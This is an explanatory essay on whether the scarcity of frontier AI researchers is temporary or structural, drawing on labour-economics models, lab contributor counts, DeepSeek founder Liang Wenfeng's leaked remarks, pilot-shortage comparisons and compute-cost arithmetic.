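# Talent Scarcity in Frontier AI Research: Temporary or Structural, and How Labs Keep Their Teams

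## What does it mean to say that AI researchers are scarce?

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models compete for a small number of people who know how to do it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, puts the pay packages of the most sought-after people at hundreds of millions of dollars and sometimes billions. Employers and journalists usually call this a talent shortage. Economists use the word "shortage" more narrowly, because some shortages end on their own as pay rises and people retrain, while others last for decades. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, argued in 2026 that the AI talent shortage will pass.

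### Frontier labs and their researchers

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses computing power as its test instead. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, and it has a separate category for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Capability is the safer test because a fixed threshold can become outdated as models advance.

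A frontier researcher is a scientist or engineer who designs, trains or improves frontier AI models. The term excludes managers, sales staff and interns. Some frontier researchers work on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. The usual measure for this stage is loss, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. The next stage, post-training, teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. It relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working together on one model, and evaluation staff measure what the finished model can do and whether it is safe to release. In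 the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, a guest says that the filtering and quality of training data matter most to how good a model is, and that training code largely determines how fast a lab can experiment.

Counts of "AI talent" range from a few hundred people to tens of millions, mostly because they cover different groups. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) distinguish people who build AI systems from people who use AI tools in other jobs and from workers whose tasks AI may change. They estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States were building AI systems in March 2026. An older definition from their institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was based on occupation alone and would give nearly 28 million. They reached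 the smaller number by training a classifier to identify job postings for AI development roles, then multiplying the share of such postings in each occupation by the number of people employed in that occupation. This method assumes that the mix of advertised jobs matches the mix of existing ones, and they note that nobody has tested this directly for AI.

Half a million is still far too high a count for the frontier, because it includes data scientists, data engineers and project managers, most of whom will never work with a frontier model before its release. Far more people work in machine learning than do research in it, and the gap is clear at consultancies. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) covers 403 firms that sell machine-learning services and employ about 3.27 million people in total. Its central estimate is that 1,121 of those people are highly technical researchers, about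 one in 2,900, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

The best public evidence on the labs themselves is the list of names at the end of each technical report. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) counted 2,708 contributors to six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 each for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They estimate a total of about 5,000 after allowing for Anthropic, xAI and others that publish no such lists. The total is rough because labs differ in whom they credit. Google's next report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists more than 3,000 people, including operations staff, and using that figure in place of the one for Gemini 1.5 would raise the six-model sum above 4,500.

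Scher and colleagues also report a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" at "sub-150". The figure is one executive's guess, but it reflects what labs bid for, which is a record of having been responsible for an expensive project.

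### Why few people have run a large training project

Most employers can't afford to give researchers practice at training frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A lab risking that much money has a strong reason to give the job to someone who has done it before, so people who already have experience get more of it.

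Small experiments can partly substitute for large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports a finding that developers needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, for around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A good doctoral student with a modest budget could have made many of them. But practitioners say that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and Scher points to research in which several of the most consequential innovations brought a different benefit at large scale than at small. So although plenty of people can come up with these ideas, they need access to large runs to know which ones will work at scale.

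AI research draws on three kinds of knowledge, and a lab can be short of one while it has plenty of another. General skill is the mathematics, programming and machine learning that universities teach and any employer can use. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down, such as how to judge whether an odd fluctuation early in a training run will matter. Team-specific knowledge, which loses value when the group breaks up, is what colleagues know about one another and their shared systems, such as whose judgement to trust on data or why a strange piece of the training code must stay as it is.

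Knowledge can stay inside a lab because it is secret or because it is tacit. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Knowledge that a company can redact has already been written down, and such knowledge tends to leak. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, it spreads when researchers gossip, change employers, or rebuild a rival's result from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

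Tacit knowledge also moves when a person changes jobs. Team-specific knowledge mostly does not, so a lab may hire a hundred excellent people and still be unable to train a good model. Lambert (2026), in *RSI's human factors*, thinks the industry badly underrates how hard it is to organise large groups of people to work well together. He writes that repeated turnover without a plan stifled xAI. But team-specific knowledge can be worth very little. In Lambert's view, Meta was right to disband its Llama group, which had a reputation for political infighting, and start again.

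### What economists mean by a shortage

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage as a sustained period when employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions. The most important part of this definition is the prevailing pay. Almost any employer would like more good people at current pay, and if a higher offer would attract them, the problem is that the offer is too low.

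People also use the word in a looser sense. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, traces its different meanings to a 1957 study by the economists David Blank and George Stigler. One is a failure to meet a social goal, such as when a country has too few teachers for the class sizes it has chosen. The market will not necessarily correct this kind of shortfall. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, examined five ways a country might be said to produce too few scientists. They found that only one, a failure to meet market demand, has a built-in remedy, because unfilled jobs push up salaries and draw young people in.

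METR's hiring shows how easily different meanings of scarcity can be confused. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of a Business Insider article, reports that METR offers up to $503,000 a year and still cannot hire enough people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says that METR can raise the money but that the supply of talent limits it. She adds that a rational society would put a larger share of its AI investment into evaluation and risk research, which is a claim about social need. A sceptic would reply that METR has vacancies because frontier labs recruit similar people for far more. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* argues that trouble hiring at the wage on offer is poor evidence of a shortage lasting years. However, Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) reports that too few people have the skills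 to audit frontier companies and that training more may take longer than many expect. If so, a higher offer from METR would mainly draw people from other jobs.

### Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage

In a textbook market, employers bid up pay until a shortage disappears. In the 1950s, however, American employers complained for years that they could not find engineers and scientists. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how such a shortage can last even when the market is working. In their account, demand keeps rising. Pay goes up in response, but by the time it reaches the level that would have balanced the market, that level has moved higher. Veneri lists the three causes in their account: a rapid and persistent rise in demand, a supply that responds weakly to pay, and slow reactions. Firms take time to notice a shortage and approve higher salaries,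 and workers take time to learn what they could earn elsewhere.

The mathematics is in a companion paper, Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. Reduced to a single market, it goes like this. Let demand at any given salary grow by *e* posts a year. Let each unit of extra pay close the gap by *m* posts, because some people enter the field and some employers give up. And let employers raise pay by *k* units a year for every post they cannot fill. The number of unfilled posts, *X*, then changes at the rate

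dX/dt = e − kmX

and settles at *e/(km)*, while pay climbs by *e/m* every year.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that demand grows by 100 posts a year, that each extra $100,000 in salary narrows the gap between demand and supply by 50 posts, and that employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for each vacancy. Vacancies settle at 200. Pay then rises by $200,000 a year but stays $400,000 below the level that would clear the market, for as long as demand keeps growing at this rate. If employers instead raise pay by $2,000 a year for each vacancy, vacancies settle at 100 and the shortfall in pay is $200,000, but pay still rises by $200,000 a year.

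If the reaction were instant, there would be no vacancies, but pay would keep rising at exactly the same rate. The market would clear at a very high price. If 150 people can lead a frontier training project and labs would like 300, labs will bid up pay until only 150 posts are worth funding, and every lab still willing to pay that rate will have filled its posts. Employers will complain, and from their perspective the people are certainly scarce, but there is no shortage in the economist's sense. Enormous pay packages are consistent with both this kind of market and the shortage Arrow and Capron describe, but only their shortage would leave vacancies open despite such high pay.

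It is hard to tell from public figures which of the two describes frontier AI. The pool is small and well connected, so news of a large offer probably travels within days, and slow reactions seem to be a weaker cause of scarcity here than they were for engineers in the 1950s. Employers may still hesitate to raise offers because, as Veneri notes, paying more to attract newcomers may mean raising everyone else's pay to avoid resentment. Arrow modelled linked markets in which one kind of specialist can partly replace another, and showed that higher demand in some of them eventually raises pay in all of them, including those where demand has not shifted. Universities and nonprofits that recruit from the same pool as the labs should therefore face higher salaries too, whatever their own hiring plans are.

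Claims of labour shortages have a poor record. *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Arrow and Capron's remark about "how little direct evidence is available" and says that unsubstantiated claims have recurred in the debate ever since. In the tight American labour market of the 1990s, Veneri looked for occupations with unusually fast job growth, unusually fast pay growth and unusually low unemployment. Seven of 68 occupations met all three criteria, and other reports supported the idea of a shortage in only one of them, special education teaching.

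### Temporary and structural shortages

A temporary shortage ends once training and hiring catch up with demand. A structural shortage persists, though not necessarily permanently, either because supply is limited by something other than time or because demand keeps outpacing it. The shortage of engineers that Arrow and Capron describe is structural for as long as demand keeps outpacing supply, even though nothing stops universities from training more engineers.

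American health care has had both temporary and lasting shortages. Employers ran short of pharmacists after grocery stores began adding pharmacies and existing pharmacies extended their hours. Wages then rose and, as Barnow and colleagues recount, demand for pharmacists fell back. Home care workers were repeatedly hard to recruit and keep because of rules on what public insurance would reimburse. More time would not have fixed that shortage, although shortages should be brief in jobs that need so little training.

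Four signs help to tell the two apart.

| Sign | Temporary shortage | Structural shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in pay | Rises quickly, then levels off relative to similar jobs | Keeps pulling away from similar jobs |
| Time to fill a post | Shortens as new people arrive | Stays long despite higher offers |
| Time to train a newcomer | Short enough for training to catch up with demand | Very long, or dependent on opportunities that are themselves scarce |
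| Work that newcomers do | Soon the same as that of experienced staff | Supporting tasks, while employers go on bidding for the same veterans |

Pay is the easiest of these signs to observe but, for the reason given above, also the easiest to misread. Barnow and colleagues regard a rise in the number and duration of vacancies as the best indication, but official American statistics lack vacancy figures for most occupations, and frontier research is far too small a field to have its own. For AI labs, the most revealing sign may be the work newcomers do, because a lab that needs one more person to lead a billion-dollar run gains little from many new graduates who can run small experiments.

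Whether a gap closes also depends on simple arithmetic. Take a field with 1,000 posts and 800 qualified people, whose number grows by 25% a year. If demand grows by 15% a year, the shortfall goes from 200 to 150 after one year and about 73 after two, and it closes after roughly 2.7 years. If demand grows by 40% a year, the shortfall doubles to 400 in the first year, reaches 710 in the second, and never closes. In general, with demand *D* and supply *S* at the start and yearly growth rates *d* and *s*, the gap closes after

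t = ln(D/S) / ln((1 + s)/(1 + d))

years, provided that *s* is larger than *d*.

When the two rates are close, a small change in either one changes the answer greatly. Demand growth of 20% stretches the wait to about five and a half years, and growth of 24% stretches it to nearly 28, so a temporary shortage can still last for decades. Real growth rates also change. High pay attracts students and discourages employers from hiring, and students take years to qualify, so the newcomers may arrive after demand has cooled. Freeman and Salzman describe a model that Freeman published in 1971, in which this delay produces recurring swings in pay, employment and enrolment. Even with constant rates, the field in the 15% example has about 40 more people than posts by the end of its third year.

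## Why might the shortage be temporary?

In May 2026, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors not to worry about a lack of AI talent, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, and one investor had asked where people building on its open models would most need skilled staff. Liang answered that every industry is short of people in its early days. He said this happened when companies first built websites and again when internet services needed engineers to run their servers, and each time enough people learned the work within two or three years. He also remembered hearing more than a decade ago that airline pilots were scarce, and said that shortage ended quickly even though pilots take a long time to train. He thinks the AI shortage has already eased greatly because companies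 can train people fast.

Liang also expects demand for researchers to shrink. He thinks too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, the large general models that underlie AI products, while the United States has perhaps three. High profit margins attracted them, but he doesn't expect those margins to last. When margins fall, he expects many companies to give up, leaving three or four serious competitors in China.

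Liang gave no figures on vacancies, pay or applicants. The investor had asked about the "ecosystem", meaning the businesses and engineers who adapt DeepSeek's models. A shortage there could end without helping frontier labs, but Liang extended his answer to the model companies themselves. His claim therefore covers both the few hundred people whom labs compete for and the far larger number who build AI systems of some kind.

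### The leaked transcript

Liang's words come from a leak that DeepSeek has not confirmed. On 22 July 2026 a Chinese media account published 52 of his remarks in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026). It said that quotations had been circulating for a month and that some wording might differ from the original. A full transcript spread at about the same time. 李 and 温 (2026) write in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, for National Business Daily, that they obtained a copy and that an institution which had invested in DeepSeek vouched for it. DeepSeek did not reply to their questions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that the company suspended its second funding round within days. The event was a closed-door meeting with potential investors, as Feng (2026) writes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*,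 though some reports wrongly describe it as a staff meeting.

The transcript's gist is more reliable than its wording. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅) published the full text as *来自微信群的"梁文锋谈话实录"（全文）* (2026). It warned that the text had been produced by speech-recognition software and edited by AI, that the speakers were not separated, and that names and numbers could be wrong. Some clearly are. One investor asks about a coding agent catching up with "MILES" and "office", which are probably garbled versions of Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models, although The Low Down takes MILES to be DeepSeek's own training software.

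In the National Business Daily text of the passage on talent, Liang says that long shortages of one kind of worker have rarely occurred, but in the English translation he says they have never occurred. "Never" is too strong, since American home care agencies, for example, have repeatedly struggled to find workers. "Rarely" is more defensible, and his own examples are a fair test of it.

### Web developers and airline pilots

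The demand for web developers did set off a rush of training. American universities awarded about 38,000 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2000 and about 59,000 in 2004, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. But by then the dot-com crash had eliminated many of the jobs that had attracted those students, and the number of degrees fell back to about 38,000 by 2009. Simpler tools such as WordPress, which appeared in 2003, also reduced the need for specialists by letting people run websites without programming. Liang's account includes only the training, but the crash and better tools also helped end the scarcity.

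It is also unclear how severe the scarcity was, because Veneri looked for American labor shortages near the height of the boom and found no well-supported case in computing. Anyone with a home computer could also learn to build websites through practice, but no one can practice billion-dollar training runs at home.

Airline pilots make a better test, because their training is slow and expensive. In China the shortage lasted much longer than Liang suggested. ChinaTravelNews' *China's airline pilots enter a "silver age" as recruitment plunges* (2026) dates it from 2010 to 2019, when fleets were growing at double-digit rates. Flying schools expanded repeatedly but could not keep up. In 2016 officials expected airlines to need 2,800 to 3,000 pilots a year for the next five years, while the country's 12 flying schools produced about 1,200, according to the aviation news service AIN (2016). Airlines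 filled part of the gap with foreigners. Some foreign captains earned as much as 1 million yuan a year in the 2000s, according to Chen and Lee. Before 2019, experienced Boeing pilots could choose among dozens of jobs at $300,000 plus perks, according to Fortune (2019).

China's pilot shortage ended when demand collapsed. Airlines largely stopped hiring foreigners for the Boeing 737 Max after two crashes led regulators to ground it in 2019. A year later the pandemic cut air travel, and there were too many pilots. Many new graduates waited six months or more for training on a particular airliner, and promotions that had taken five or six years began to take seven or eight. If air traffic had kept growing, the shortage might well have continued into the 2020s.

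Events in the United States fit Liang's account better. As travel recovered after the pandemic, the large airlines filled their vacancies by hiring from regional ones. The regional airlines responded by raising average pay for newly hired co-pilots from roughly $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 by 2024. GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that pilot certifications grew by about 10% from 2017 to 2024, with most of the increase starting in 2021. After about three years, regional airlines were moving back towards their earlier staffing levels. Weaker demand also helped, as large airlines slowed their hiring in 2024, partly because new aircraft arrived late.

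The aviation industry still disagrees about whether the American pilot shortage is over. *The pipeline squeeze*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports a weak job market in 2026 but also a forecast that the world will need 300,000 new pilots by 2034. *US Pilot Demographics Could Challenge Long-Term Growth* (2026), from the airlines' trade body IATA, describes a structural challenge caused by coming retirements and the high cost of training. Airlines benefit from a plentiful supply of pilots, so their warnings should be discounted somewhat, but those warnings don't support the idea that the shortage was solved years ago.

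### The cobweb model

American computing students who graduated in 2004 had chosen their degree during a boom and finished it after a crash. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), Richard Freeman argued that this kind of mistiming is built into the market. In his model, high salaries attract students to engineering, and those students push salaries down when they graduate together about four years later. Smaller classes follow, which bring the shortage back.

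To see how one cycle works, suppose a degree takes four years and eight students enrol for every $1,000 of the starting salary at the time they enrol. Employers hire 10 fewer graduates for every $1,000 increase in the starting salary. At first the market balances at 800 graduates a year and a salary of $100,000. Then a new technology leads employers to want 360 more graduates a year at any given salary.

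Graduating classes stay at 800 for four years because those students enrolled before the change, and employers bid the salary up to $136,000. That salary attracts 1,088 students a year, and when they graduate, employers will hire them all only at about $107,000. The lower salary attracts only 858 students a year, so four years later pay rises to about $130,000. The market would balance permanently at a salary of $120,000 and 960 graduates a year, but enrollment keeps overshooting and undershooting that level.

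| Years after demand rises | Graduates a year, if students go by today's salary | Starting salary | Graduates a year, if students look ahead | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 800 | $136,000 | 800 | $136,000 |
| 4–7 | 1,088 | $107,200 | 960 | $120,000 |
| 8–11 | 858 | $130,200 | 960 | $120,000 |
| 12–15 | 1,042 | $111,800 | 960 | $120,000 |

More generally, suppose each extra $1,000 in salary attracts *b* more students and leads employers to hire *d* fewer graduates. Every four years, the gap between the salary and its long-run level is multiplied by −*b*/*d*. In the example this is −0.8, so each swing is a fifth smaller than the last. If students responded more strongly than employers (*b* > *d*), the swings would grow.

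The right-hand columns of the table show what happens if students foresee the influx of graduates. They know that $136,000 won't last, so only 960 enrol, and the market settles as soon as they graduate. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen gave Freeman a similar answer in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004). They agreed that enrolment responds strongly to pay, but they modelled students as looking ahead to the earnings of a whole career. They found that this fitted the American record without assuming that students repeatedly misjudge future pay. On their account, booms and busts in engineering come mainly from changes in demand, such as cuts in defence spending and research budgets, which students often can't foresee.

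Chinese flight training could support either account. The Civil Aviation Flight University of China took in 2,367 students in 2017 and a record 2,820 in 2019, just before the market collapsed. It plans to admit only about 700 in 2026, and if air travel keeps growing, classes that small could help cause the next shortage. This pattern looks like a cobweb, but applicants in 2019 could not have foreseen the pandemic, so the record class doesn't prove they were short-sighted.

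Both models predict that high pay will bring in more AI researchers, which supports Liang's case, but they differ on whether a glut will follow. Under both, the main wave of graduates has probably yet to arrive. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most students who chose a four-year degree because of it will finish in 2027 at the earliest, and new doctoral students will take longer. If the shortage had already eased greatly by May 2026, most of the relief must have come from people changing fields and from on-the-job training.

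### Degrees, conferences and newcomers

The *AI Talent Report*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in January 2025, compared the supply of AI talent with demand. It sorted more than 2,300 American fields of study by their relevance to AI. Between 2010 and 2022, the annual number of relevant bachelor's degrees more than doubled, while master's degrees rose by 71% and doctorates by 48%. Almost 60% of the relevant doctorates in 2022 went to non-citizens, so immigration rules affect how much of this supply American labs can use. However, the council estimated that researchers arriving after a doctorate abroad roughly balanced those leaving.

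China trains more people than the United States. International figures are less detailed, so the council compared all science and engineering degrees, about a third of which have little to do with AI. In 2022 China awarded nearly six times as many of these bachelor's degrees as the United States. It awarded 65% more doctorates in 2018 and 99% more in 2022. Among researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a prestigious machine-learning conference, the share working in Chinese companies rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share in American companies fell from 59% to 42%. But the council found that the United States still produced 90% more of the top AI researchers with doctorates, despite awarding half as many science and engineering doctorates. Degree counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people a frontier lab would want.

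NeurIPS submissions grew roughly 18% a year, from about 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. Some of this growth comes from researchers each submitting more papers, with AI tools to help write them, but the number of people able to do publishable machine-learning research has probably grown quickly too.

The council nevertheless concluded that demand seemed to be growing faster than supply. From 2015 to 2022, job postings for AI software work grew an average of 31.7% a year, compared with 8.2% for relevant bachelor's degrees, 8.5% for master's degrees and 2.9% for doctorates. If the qualified workforce really grew that much more slowly than demand, the gap would not close.

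Postings that ask for AI skills may not have grown by 31.7% a year. The council also put their total increase from 2015 to 2023 at 257%, which is only about 17% a year. At 31.7% a year, postings would have grown almost sevenfold by 2022. Either they fell steeply in 2023, or the yearly average gives too much weight to a few exceptional years. Even the lower rate is about twice the growth rate for bachelor's and master's degrees.

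A bigger problem is that growth in graduating classes does not measure growth in the workforce. A field of 10,000 people that gains 3,000 graduates a year grows by 30% in the first year, even if the graduating class stays the same size. The council noted that its measures of supply and demand were directly comparable only in growth, not in level. Its figures can show that graduating classes are growing more slowly than employers' demand for AI skills, but not whether the number of qualified people is falling further behind that demand.

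Degree counts also miss people who enter by other routes. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they awarded 1,484 in computer science, and many physicists and mathematicians could also learn the work. The council pointed out that OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school. AI researchers need no licence and can study open models and published papers at home, so the field should be able to absorb newcomers faster than aviation, where pilots need a licence and, in the United States, usually 1,500 hours of flight experience before they can join an airline.

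It is hard to establish how quickly new staff become productive, because labs do not publish this information. The best evidence for Liang's view is DeepSeek itself. In the text that 虎嗅 published, he described its early staff as a random group of ordinary people and attributed the talent gap between China and the United States to computing power. The company started in 2023 and by January 2025 had released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Liang was probably being modest about his staff, and DeepSeek grew out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which already had engineers and a large stock of chips. Even so, a group with little experience of frontier models came close to the frontier in about two years.

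Other remarks at the same meeting are harder to reconcile with plentiful talent. Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which means writing and marking examples for a model to learn from. A company with capable people to spare would presumably give much of that work to others. He explained that labelling was too expensive to do on a large scale, and that good labelling costs as much in China as in the United States. If China had a surplus of people with the necessary expertise, they would probably cost less.

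### Would fewer companies need fewer researchers?

Liang's prediction that companies will drop out makes sense up to a point. Ten companies training similar models need ten teams to solve many of the same problems. If six of the companies stop, the other four can hire their researchers.

Total demand for researchers might not fall, though, because the remaining companies may grow. By Scher and colleagues' contributor counts, a recent Chinese model takes about 180 people, while GPT-5 took 470. Ten companies with 180 researchers each would employ 1,800. If mergers and closures left only four companies, each with a team as large as the one credited for GPT-5, they would employ 1,880, slightly more than before.

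The United States is already close to the outcome that Liang expects for China. By his count, only about three companies there build the leading models, yet American companies have bid the most fiercely for researchers. Liang could still be right if much of this bidding comes from companies trying to catch up, especially Meta, and eases once they succeed or give up. But the end of the shortage would then depend on how long a few very rich companies are willing to keep trying, which two or three years of training would not determine.

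### How large is the pool?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that more people can do this work than the bidding suggests. In August 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reported his view that some companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names". Altman thought OpenAI could probably find many thousands of people able to help discover the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He guessed that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people worldwide could do such work.

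Those numbers are far above David Luan's guess that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget. But Altman was estimating how many people have the ability, while Luan was estimating how many have earned enough trust to take charge. Both could be right if most of the people Altman had in mind have never had the chance to prove themselves. In that case, the supply could grow quickly once labs were willing to try people without a track record.

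Altman and Liang both had something to gain from describing the pool as large. Altman said Meta had been offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If thousands of others could do the same work, Meta was overpaying, OpenAI could replace the people it lost, and those who stayed had a weaker case for a raise. Liang was speaking to people investing in his company, for whom a lack of researchers would be a serious risk. He also told them keeping his team stable was the one interest he would not give up, which suggests that he did not regard his own researchers as easy to replace. The White House economists were arguing for more university places and easier immigration, both of which look more useful if demand is outrunning supply and enough capable people are available to fill the gap.

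Altman's claim could be true even though he has an interest in it, and he partly argued against that interest in the same interview. He described an intense competition for "a very small number of people" and said the market might stay that way, given the economic value they create and how much labs spend on computing power.

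## Why might the shortage last?

Even if Altman is right that tens of thousands of people could do frontier research, most of them would first need somewhere to learn it. Large training runs are expensive, and the companies that can afford them have been hiring university teachers, publishing less and drawing fewer researchers from abroad. Labs could also keep bidding for researchers after the pool has grown, because they would still compete for the people who make the best use of their computing power.

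### Computing power as a training ground

OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that it was projected to spend $50 billion that year (Quartz, 2026), which implies that spending has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year for nine years. Only a handful of companies can spend that much, whereas a government research programme could have matched OpenAI's 2017 spending. By Epoch AI's count, five labs made up the frontier of AI computing in late 2025.

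Most of the practice these labs offer comes before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to basic research, producing synthetic training data, and scaling experiments, in which researchers train smaller models to predict how a larger one will behave. Junior staff can learn from this work without leading a final run, so the labs probably train more people than you would guess from their few released models. But an outsider who wanted the same practice would have to pay for the experiments as well as the final run.

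Bigger budgets don't necessarily let more researchers learn by leading a frontier training run. If a lab's budget triples while its largest run becomes three times as expensive, the lab can afford no more of those runs than before. OpenAI's computing budget was due to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, and the cost of a frontier model's final run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year. If both trends held, about the same number of people would get to lead such a run, however many students qualified.

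DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng blames a lack of computing power for China's gaps in talent, models and applications, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. But he expects the talent shortage to pass because companies can train people fast.

The two claims conflict if he meant that researchers become good by using a lot of computing power. Chinese labs could then train people quickly only up to the scale their chips allow. Beyond that, the talent shortage would last as long as the chip shortage, which depends on American export controls and Chinese factories. Chips are scarce even for DeepSeek, China's best-known lab. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a reading of the leaked minutes, reports that Huawei allocated the lab 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies.

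The claims are compatible if he meant that Chinese researchers are as able as American ones but achieve less because they have fewer chips. On that reading, China is short of chips rather than people, and its researchers would catch up once they had the chips. This is probably closer to what he meant, since he described his own staff as ordinary people. He also said, in Momentum Works' translation, that exploratory research needs very few chips and depends on having many people think about a problem. He made an exception to his rule for high-quality data labelling, where he said Chinese labs trail because they started late. He expected them to solve most of that problem within a year, with neither money nor chips limiting their pace.

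So the remark narrows his prediction but does not refute it. His web developers needed only a cheap computer to practise on, and people who adapt open models or test ideas at small scale are in a similar position. People who lead the largest training runs need far more computing power to practise, so the wait for more of them depends on how quickly that power spreads.

AI computing capacity is spreading fast. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index survey, estimates that the world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI thinks that most of it probably lies outside the frontier labs. Companies that follow those labs also save money, because they can reproduce what worked elsewhere without paying for the failed experiments. However, their staff then miss the practice of deciding which experiments to run. Because these staff would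 only know how to build last year's model, the leading labs would keep bidding for the few people with experience choosing the design of a new one.

### Superstar pay

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why a few performers earn enormous sums when many others are nearly as good. Audiences will not accept quantity in place of quality, so two dull concerts are no substitute for one good one. A performer can also often reach a larger audience at little extra cost, as when a record sells a million copies instead of a thousand. A slightly better performer can therefore take a large share of the market and earn far more than the others. In a paper the following year, Rosen applied similar reasoning to managers. A good decision at the top of an organisation improves all the work below it, so the most able people tend to run the largest operations.

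Both accounts fit AI research. Devising a better way to mix training data takes no more work for 100,000 chips than for 100, and combining several mediocre methods does not produce a good one.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute, and one researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1% less. The lab saves $100 million a year, and it could pay the researcher almost that much without losing money. More generally, a researcher who reduces the compute needed by a fraction *g* is worth *gC* a year to a lab that spends *C*.

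Real budgets are now about this large. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). At that rate, its R&D compute costs more than $8.9 billion a year, so saving 1% of it is worth at least $89 million a year.

The value of the same saving has since risen. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. If half of that went to research, research spending was running at about $20 billion a year, and a 1% saving was worth about $200 million a year. A researcher's value to the company could have doubled within months even if the researcher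 had not improved.

A lab does not have to pay a researcher's full value, though. Suppose one lab spends $20 billion a year on research compute and another spends $10 billion, and one researcher would save either lab 1% of that spending while a second would save 0.8%. The better researcher is worth $40 million a year more than the other to the larger lab, but only $20 million more to the smaller one. The larger lab can therefore hire the better researcher by offering a premium of just over $20 million a year, and it keeps the rest of the gain. If both labs doubled their budgets, the premium would double too.

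In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier used a model of this kind to explain chief executives' pay. They estimated that replacing the 250th-ranked executive with the best one would raise a company's value by only 0.016%. In very large companies, that was enough to explain why the best executive earned several times as much as the 250th.

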